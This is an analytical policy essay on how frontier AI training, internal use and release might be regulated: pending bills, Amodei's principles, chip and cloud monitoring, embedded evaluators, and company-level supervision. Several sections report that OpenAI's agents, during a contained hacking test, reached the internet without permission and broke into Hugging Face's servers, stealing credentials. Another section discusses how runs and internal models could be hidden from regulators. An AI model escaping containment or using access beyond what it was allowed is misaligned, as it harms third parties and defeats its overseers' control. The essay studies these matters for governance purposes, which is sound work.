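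Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, but the bill has not moved. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

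Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of ending a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump prefers companies to police themselves, and the accord he and the leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight, though some sceptical Republicans may help. Cruz has said he hopes the two parties can agree next year on catastrophic risk, which makes emergency powers and required testing more likely than a licence to train.

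### Amodei's five principles

The head of a company that such laws would bind has now asked for more than most of these bills contain. On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model, start using one internally or release one, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
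3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The law would tie the pace of development to progress on safety.

The second and fifth principles contain powers over training that work differently. Under the second, an authority would decide whether a particular model's risk was unacceptable. Prime's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that the testing would include attempts to break through a company's protection of its models and algorithms. An inspector can make those attempts before a training run starts.

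For the fifth, Amodei considered two methods. The government could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers the second because it rewards a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows everyone down. This is a fair point about incentives, but a cap is easier to apply before training because nobody has to predict or measure a model's abilities.

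Mynavi News reports that federal law would be a minimum, leaving states free in many areas to set stricter rules. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every safety rule. Infocom reports that Amodei wants a law because a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), believes companies could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement under Amodei's approach. In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case cannot work while scientists are unable to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry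 on as before, but with official approval. This objection applies to every approval scheme, especially one that requires approval before training. It also supports a general pause or cap, which does not depend on an examiner's judgment of each model.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them, noting that its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for. They set a very high threshold for blocking a model, and the July attack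 on Hugging Face would have fallen far short of it. The draft is also in tension with Anthropic's position in June, when it opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Anthropic can answer Bullock by backing a bill that contains the five principles, but nobody has introduced one yet.

### From notice to consent

A legislature could adopt these instruments one step at a time, from least to most strict. The first step requires the developer to give notice of its planned compute and start date. The second requires it to finish a risk assessment before training, and the authority may ask questions. Under the third, the developer may proceed unless the authority objects and stops the run. Under the fourth, the developer must wait until the authority agrees.

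Anthropic's postponed pretraining run shows what each step would change. Under a notice rule, the government would have known in the autumn that a run was due in November, and would have learned of the new date. With a required assessment, it would also have known that Anthropic considered its security insufficient. At the third step, an official could have ordered the delay if Anthropic had not chosen it. At the fourth, Anthropic could not have started in November if the official had not yet made a decision.

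Each step requires more of the government than the last. A clerk can receive a notice, but reviewing an assessment takes expertise, and an official who objects needs evidence that will stand up in court. Requiring consent also takes enough staff to answer applications quickly. A legislature that went straight to requiring consent without the experts and staff would get either long queues or automatic approvals.

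The main argument for going step by step is that officials would learn from the notices and assessments what a sound plan looks like. The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. By November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted far more than the transparency laws the company had backed a year earlier, and Congress had passed nothing in the meantime. A law could deal with this by fixing the later steps in advance, for example by making consent compulsory once any developer's model passes a named test. Legislators would have to agree on the test now, but they would not have to find a majority again after an accident.

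### Which instruments could stop a run before it starts?

Treaty proposals would go further than any national bill. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require countries to declare and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so developers could still do that under supervision, but they could not train models near the present frontier. No government has adopted the draft.

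The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Stage | Trigger | Main duty | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice can fall before training; other duties mainly from release | 10^25 FLOP | Notify within two weeks, assess and reduce risks | Release only |
| California SB 53 | In force | Release and internal use | 10^26 FLOP; most duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework and reports, report incidents | None |
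| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Mainly release | Close to California's | Publish framework, report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Transparency | None |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Public release | Services that could shape public opinion | Security assessment and filing | Release |
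| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, fines deferred | Whole life of the model | 10^26 FLOP and further conditions | Assess risks and report results | Orders to stop or correct violations |
| US Order 14409 | In force | Before release | Advanced models | Early government access | No licensing power |
| US Order 14110 | Rescinded 2025 | Before and during training | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | Report plans, security and test results | None |
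| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Before training and before use | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Security, shutdown ability, safety protocol | Through the courts |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | Mainly release; orders at any stage | 10^26 FLOP, with duties that rise with company size | Framework, audits, reports | Emergency orders, including on development |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No text published | Release | Most advanced models | Duty of care | Release |
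| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | In Senate committee | Release, with information during development | 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing | Release |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Training, internal use and release | Models at or near the frontier | Assessments, testing, evaluators inside the company | All three stages |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Introduced | Development and release | Advanced AI; listed abilities for the ban | Stop until a federal agency exists | General pause, then a ban on superintelligence |
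| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Proposal | Before training | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Declare smaller runs | Prohibits larger runs |

No law in force gives an authority a general power to refuse a frontier training run. South Korea's minister might be able to order a company to stop if it had broken its duty to manage risks, but the order would be a penalty for the violation, not a judgement that the run was too dangerous. Among the American bills, the FRONTIER Act could stop a run in advance only if the secretary could show an impending catastrophe, and the Sanders and Casar bill could do so only by stopping every developer's runs. Amodei's principles come closest to letting an official examine one planned run and refuse it, but they are still an essay, not a bill. To turn them into a bill, legislators would have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk from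 a model that nobody has trained, and what happens if the official hasn't answered by the planned start date.

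## Can a regulator detect a training run or a hidden model?

A regulator can refuse a training run only if someone reports it or it leaves traces that outsiders can find. Similarly, a company could ignore a requirement to get permission before using a model internally if nobody outside knew the model existed. Even when a company publicises its plans, outsiders may have no way to check what it says. They cannot check Anthropic's account of its postponed pretraining run, for example, as Tech Trenches complained.

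### What each stage leaves visible

A large training run needs a building full of chips, which is hard to hide. The chips come from a few suppliers, the power company must provide a large connection, and the cooling equipment is visible from space. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has billing records. But this evidence shows only that the developer could train a large model, because it could be using the same chips to answer customers' questions.

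Release leaves much better evidence, because an inspector can open an account and test the model.

A model used only inside a company leaves almost no trace for outsiders to find. Staff use it on servers that look like any others, and customers never see it. METR's study of Anthropic covered the three recent models that the company had kept internal, as well as an unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express. METR could include them only because Anthropic gave it access.

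### The footprint of 10^26 FLOP

Most American laws and bills start at 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size, lasting a hundred days, would need roughly 33,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip since 2023, and would draw about 46 megawatts. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they average 35 per cent of peak speed, each completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in a hundred days, and 10^26 divided by that gives the number of chips. The power estimate allows 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

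A site that size would have stood out when President Biden's executive order set this threshold in 2023. By September 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts. The table shows how long training runs of three sizes would take if they used the whole site. The last column assumes newer chips that each do 2.5 times the work of an H100 and draw 2 kilowatts.

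| Training compute | 33,000 H100s, 46 megawatts | 946 megawatts of H100s | 946 megawatts of newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 days | 12 hours | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 day | 70 minutes | 40 minutes |

These times are too short, because nobody can efficiently train one model on several hundred thousand chips at once. But a developer could put 5 per cent of the site's power into a run for 100 days and use the rest to serve customers. The site would look the same as usual from the outside, and so would its electricity bill.

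Smaller runs can also produce strong models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained a model competitive with the leading ones of the time on 2,048 chips in about two months. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, those chips would draw about 3 megawatts. A regulator can find the largest sites fairly easily, but it can't tell from their size whether a particular run is under way.

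### Counting chips and reading their logs

Cloud providers already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that providers could therefore report large training runs without looking at customers' data. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024, for foreign customers whose models might help hackers. The run above takes 79 million chip-hours, so a single provider could not overlook it, but a customer could hide it by dividing the work among several providers unless they all reported to the same authority. Such reporting would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, but not Google, Meta and xAI when they train in their own data centres.

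A chip registry would fill some of that gap by recording who owns each advanced chip and where it is. H100s usually come in servers of eight, each weighing about 130 kilograms, so 33,000 chips arrive in more than 500 tonnes of equipment. The registry would have to start at the factory, because a list of sales would miss many of the chips Google designs for its own use. It would also have to deal with smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

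Neither method reveals what a chip is doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out. The title refers to the DeepMind model behind the formula for loss. Software built into each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training, including the data, code and saved checkpoints. Inspectors would read the logs of randomly chosen chips, check that the fingerprints match the declared run, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the record is genuine. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large stock without the logging.

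Random sampling makes inspecting chip logs practical even on a huge site. If an undeclared run uses 5 per cent of the chips, inspectors who check 60 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used in it (1 − 0.95^60). If a developer used every chip for a few days, the first log the inspectors read would reveal the run, provided the log went back far enough. But the logs have to resist tampering by a company that has excellent engineers and physical possession of the chips.

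Nobody has deployed such a system at scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Location checks are closer to use, but they don't show what a chip is computing. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had developed optional software to estimate a chip's location, and a US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supported that bill and two other bills in his November essay.

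Inspectors who visit a data center can look for signs of training in its power use. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how tens of thousands of chips pausing together during training could instantly change a site's power use by tens of megawatts. Power use is smoother when the chips are serving customers. This sign is becoming less reliable because operators now even out the swings with batteries and dummy calculations.

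Of these tools, only whistleblowing works as well for internal use as for training. If 200 people know about an undeclared run or a concealed model, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. Employees influence one another, so the figure could be much lower in a company where people fear for their jobs. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose work involves managing serious safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the cluster may not qualify.

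OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but sees a possible chilling effect. Employees elsewhere may also conclude that sharing safety information is risky. A law protecting reports to a named agency would at least give them a safe place to report.

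### Why a compute threshold weakens

Even if a regulator could count operations perfectly, a fixed compute threshold would miss more models each year, because training is becoming more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a tenfold fall in about 27 months. If that trend continued, a model that needs 33,000 H100s for 100 days in December 2026 would need 3,300 by early 2029, drawing less than 5 megawatts. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, but the threshold would miss more models over time even at 14 months.

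Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google has done with its Gemini models. Split across four sites, the run above would need only 12 megawatts at each, and plenty of ordinary data centres use more than that. Training over the public internet is much less advanced. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. A rule that counts a developer's total compute can still work if the developer honestly reports all its sites, but otherwise inspectors have to find every one.

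Reinforcement learning (RL) is especially easy to spread across different locations. Many copies of the model try tasks independently and send back their results, so they don't need the fast connections that pretraining does. An inspector who looked only for one tightly linked cluster could miss much of the training.

A developer or a customer can also make a finished model more capable by using more computing power when they run it. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 5 per cent of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Hacking suits this approach because the attacker can tell which attempt worked. This involves no training, so it does not add to the count of training operations.

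These changes have already affected how much compute companies use for their best models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. It explained that OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by adding RL to a smaller model than by pretraining a bigger one. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, so the case does not show that compute no longer matters. But a rule that required a stricter review only when compute rose would not have required one for GPT-5. An official who watched only Anthropic's compute would also have missed its recent speed-up, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute.

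A regulator can still use compute to decide which companies to look at, because a company with no large cluster is unlikely to be training a frontier model from scratch. But compute is a poor guide to which of a company's models is dangerous. Amodei would instead limit models by capability and have a qualified agency choose the levels, though he proposed no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Satellites and electricity bills cannot measure capability, so someone would have to test the models inside the company.

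### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He considered this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for others. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

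Anthropic went further than OpenAI in the following weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that a METR team had started to get this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed.

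METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator also raises doubts about independence. Accenture does the work through its AI business, Faculty, and Anthropic pays for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. This seems sensible,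 since a firm that could lose a large contract has a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks it to be.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, shows what deep access can achieve. According to the statement by McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced, the study was a separate project that began before the September promise. Anthropic redacted the report heavily, but it includes a table of the important evidence that the researchers could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

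A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the August risk report that Anthropic had shared with METR. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report would have had far less information. The review is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators could enforce a gate on internal use, though METR could only publish its disagreement.

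OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, which is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz argues that the projects fall short of Altman's pledge because they are brief pilots without access to Slack, they limit whom the assessors may talk to, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

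Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published detailed terms for its pilot assessment at OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

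Under these terms, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public and the government may never learn of a problem. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose them or edit their reports.

McCandlish defended the redactions at Anthropic by arguing that the details could help rivals go faster. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but a regulator could read it in confidence.

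### What a violator stands to lose

The less likely a company is to be caught, the larger the fine needed to deter it. Suppose skipping a gate is worth $500 million to a developer. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the fine has to exceed $500 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.5 billion. At public release, detection is almost certain, so a fine just over $500 million is enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low in either case, although a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents.

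| Stage | How a violation comes to light | Strongest sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip and cloud records, inspection, staff | Stop the run, cut off chips, order the developer to delete the weights | Small or scattered runs, and copies of the weights |
| Internal use | Staff, embedded evaluators, an accident | Order the company to withdraw access, fine it | Little evidence until something goes wrong |
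| Hosted release | Anyone can see it | Block sales, order a withdrawal, fine a share of turnover | Harm before withdrawal |
| Weight release | Anyone can see it | Fine or prosecute the publisher | Copies stay in circulation |

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A similar order would cost a frontier developer far more than most fines, and it would remove the benefit of breaking the rule. It would not work if the developer had already used the model to build a successor, unless the order also covered the successor.

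A US company that trains in a foreign data centre is still subject to US law, which could require it to declare the run and to admit inspectors if the host country allowed them in. A foreign company is much harder to regulate. The United States can restrict the chips and cloud services it buys. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants limits on China's remote access to data centres alongside export controls. These measures slow a foreign developer whether or not its next model is dangerous, so they cannot replace judging a particular run.

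A release gate reaches further than a training gate. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they trained it, so a company that wants European customers has to comply. Regulators lose this leverage over a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free. They can still punish domestic companies that use the model, but they cannot recall the files.

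A release gate is therefore the easiest to enforce, at least against companies that want paying customers. A training gate is reasonably enforceable against the few companies that own or rent very large clusters in cooperative countries, because they cannot hide their chips and have a great deal to lose. It would be weak against a group using smuggled or scattered chips, and would require a treaty with inspections to work against a foreign government. A training gate is therefore somewhat unfair, because it mainly constrains the developers who are easiest to watch. This matters less if those developers are also the closest to dangerous capabilities, as they are in 2026, but they may not remain so if the compute needed keeps falling.

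A requirement to get permission before using a model internally is the hardest kind to enforce from outside the company. It may be the easiest to enforce from inside, because evaluators with good access can see which models staff are using. This takes no satellites or new chips, but it does require a law that lets evaluators report an internal-only model to an authority without the developer's permission. None of the agreements at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to allow such reports.

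## Should rules attach to uses or companies instead of models?

A reviewer deciding whether to permit training or deployment judges one model at a time, whereas an evaluator who works inside a company can see its security, its staff and all of its models. Some critics think that judging single models is the wrong approach and would regulate what people do with AI instead. Others who share that criticism would regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems.

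### Regulating what people do with AI

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a model is only a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. It does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He concludes that the law should treat a model like a computer or a pen and punish the person who does harm with it.

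He also fears that licensing would concentrate power in developers and in the board that issues the licences, which could be the most powerful group in the world. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so a developer that has to prove safety will offer the public a narrow service and keep the full model for its own staff. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, everyone else will want the full model too, and some will steal it or bribe someone who has it.

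Howard would still regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, and he would require anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, to disclose it. Some connections would need safety checks and audits in advance. This requirement is much like a gate, except that it applies to whoever makes the connection.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach similar conclusions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think its risks come mainly from deployment. In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write a phishing email. The model has no information that would distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on what the criminal does next. Refusing all such requests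 would also block honest users, so email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences.

In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan list three signs that a government is going beyond normal regulation: restricting an activity because of harms that have not happened yet, burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal lawmaking process. They argue that a measure with more of these signs needs a stronger justification. They oppose licensing of releases, but they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They see little point in stricter limits because adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months.

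Rules on use can also be burdensome. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI at the White House, and the lawyer Ketan Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill, HB 1709, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The bill would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI materially affected a person's access to jobs, credit or other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. They add that users can rarely tell whether a model learned to deceive during training, and may be the ones it deceives.

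### When the developer is the user

Howard's premise still describes pretraining fairly well, since a model that only predicts text has no means of acting. It fails during RL and testing, when the developer gives the model tools in order to improve or measure it. OpenAI was both developing and using its model when the agents broke into Hugging Face. A law on uses could cover such work, but only if the law named it. Howard's examples of high-risk areas, quoted in Willison (2024), are healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. They don't include a hacking test that the company believes it has sealed off from the internet. Disclosure would not have helped either, because OpenAI did not know about the internet connection.

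Narayanan and Kapoor relied on a different safeguard, arguing that a system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI went ahead with its July test even though one of its teams had noticed agents in training reaching the internet without permission. The agents got access to Hugging Face's servers by breaking in, without anyone having trusted them with it.

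Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences that protect the target instead of restricting the model, but these had mixed results. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, but only after losing credentials and data. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after its own incidents had noticed nothing.

In September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the two argued that known methods would have prevented the July attack, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies organise themselves as a key way to slow frontier AI development. This kind of liability is compatible with Howard's position. He objected to making toolmakers answer for their customers, because only large companies with well-funded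 legal teams could then afford to make tools, but a company that runs its own agents has no customer to answer for.

The incidents also weaken some of the case against gates. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's test, restricting a developer because its customers might commit crimes burdens someone who is not responsible. But a developer is responsible when its own agents break into other companies' systems, and this has already happened. The test therefore gives less reason to oppose a gate before the RL phase or testing than to oppose a release gate meant to prevent misuse.

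In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest that rules work better when lawmakers can identify the harm precisely and know who is best placed to prevent it. The email provider may be best placed to prevent phishing, while the developer is best placed to prevent harm from agents that escape during a test.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large AI developers as companies. They compare these developers to banks because the safety of a hosted AI model depends on the company's continuing work. A bank's products can likewise become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier through something its maker does later.

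Some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent these failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons might work with a weaker model that has some. A reviewer who examined each model separately could approve both.

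Rules about models are also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts. If a company uses a regulated model to find a better design and trains a smaller model with that design, it is unclear whether the rules should cover the smaller model. Lawmakers could list dangerous behaviours instead of counting compute, but a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

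Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A new company that planned to spend that much would therefore come under the law before it had trained anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties for companies without endorsing a particular set. The lightest would require a company to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using, and to disclose risky decisions made between reports. Stricter versions would require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

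After Anthropic withheld Mythos, Ball argued for fairly light regulation in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He rejected licensing modelled on the FDA because he thought AI's risks were too varied for one agency and licensing would concentrate too much power. He proposed transparency rules, government testing, and private audits of the biggest developers.

A developer could evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already deals with such evasion in banking, labour and bankruptcy cases, and that it would be easy to spot among so few companies.

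They have a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to companies that spend far less. They argue that the leading developers would still need supervision, and that a separate regime might cover the companies trailing them if there were few enough. Otherwise they favour large investments in protecting infrastructure, and they admit that they have no very good answer. If costs fall as fast as the projection cited in *Certified Safe*, by 2028 a developer could match a frontier model of 2024 for a thousandth of their spending threshold. Their definition also covers only general-purpose AI, so it would exclude a company that trained only protein-design models, however much it spent.

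### One unreleased model under each rule

The research model behind most of the July attack is a useful test case because OpenAI never meant to release it. The table shows what each rule would have required if it had been in force from the start of 2026 and OpenAI had obeyed it.

| Rule | Before the RL run | After the warning signs in May | Before the July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on high-risk uses | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the law lists hacking tests |
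| Company supervision, reports only | General duties on risk and security | A report by the next deadline | An audit might find that monitoring is off |
| Company supervision with power to intervene | The same duties | A report, and possibly an order to pause | Possibly an order to pause |
| Training gate before the run | Proof of containment and monitoring | Nothing, unless the permit requires reports | Nothing, unless the permit covers tests |
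| Training gate during the run | Agreed conditions for stopping | A halt until OpenAI has fixed the problem | A review, if the gate covers tests |
| Release gate | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Use-based rules might have had some effect after the attack, because Hugging Face could have sued, which would have given OpenAI a reason to be more careful next time. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and a release gate could have applied only to that model.

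How well company supervision would have worked depends on timing. Suppose OpenAI had understood the warning signs by 31 May and had to report every three months. The agent actions that Hugging Face recovered begin 39 days later, on 9 July, so there would have been a 43 per cent chance (39 in 91) of a report falling due in between. A monthly report would certainly have fallen due in that time. But if officials had received it on 30 June and taken two weeks to respond, they would have answered on 14 July, after the attack had ended.

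A training gate before the run would have helped only if the reviewer had asked how OpenAI would monitor its tests as well as its training. A gate during the run would probably have worked best if unauthorised internet access was one of the conditions for stopping, because agents gained such access in late May. It would still have relied on OpenAI to report what its staff had seen.

Dubach also notes that the incident involved a whole agent system, including its tools, permissions, network paths and monitoring, so a reviewer who examined only the weights would have missed much of the cause. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting very basic engineering practices. A Lawfare article criticizes OpenAI's account for dwelling on how capable its models were instead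 of on negligence. Accepting OpenAI's account gives more reason to require permission for powerful models, while accepting Khlaaf's gives more reason to supervise the company.

### Supervision without a default of "no"

Supporters of gates object that if a supervisor can only watch and intervene, the company can carry on until the supervisor acts. In the example above, the July test would have gone ahead while officials were reading the report. If a gate before testing had worked like the training authorisation in *Certified Safe*, OpenAI would have had to wait during a two-week review, and Hugging Face would not have been exposed in that time.

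A gate also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that its work is safe. Without a gate, a supervisor who wants to stop a company has to show that its work is dangerous, perhaps in court. Neither is easy to show with today's tests, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. A gate will therefore hold back some harmless models, and much of the disagreement is about whether people fear that more than letting a dangerous model through.

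Requiring permission for each model also creates more work for officials. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so it alone would have needed a decision about every six weeks. A supervisor overseeing the whole company could spread the same effort over the year and focus on whatever looked worst.

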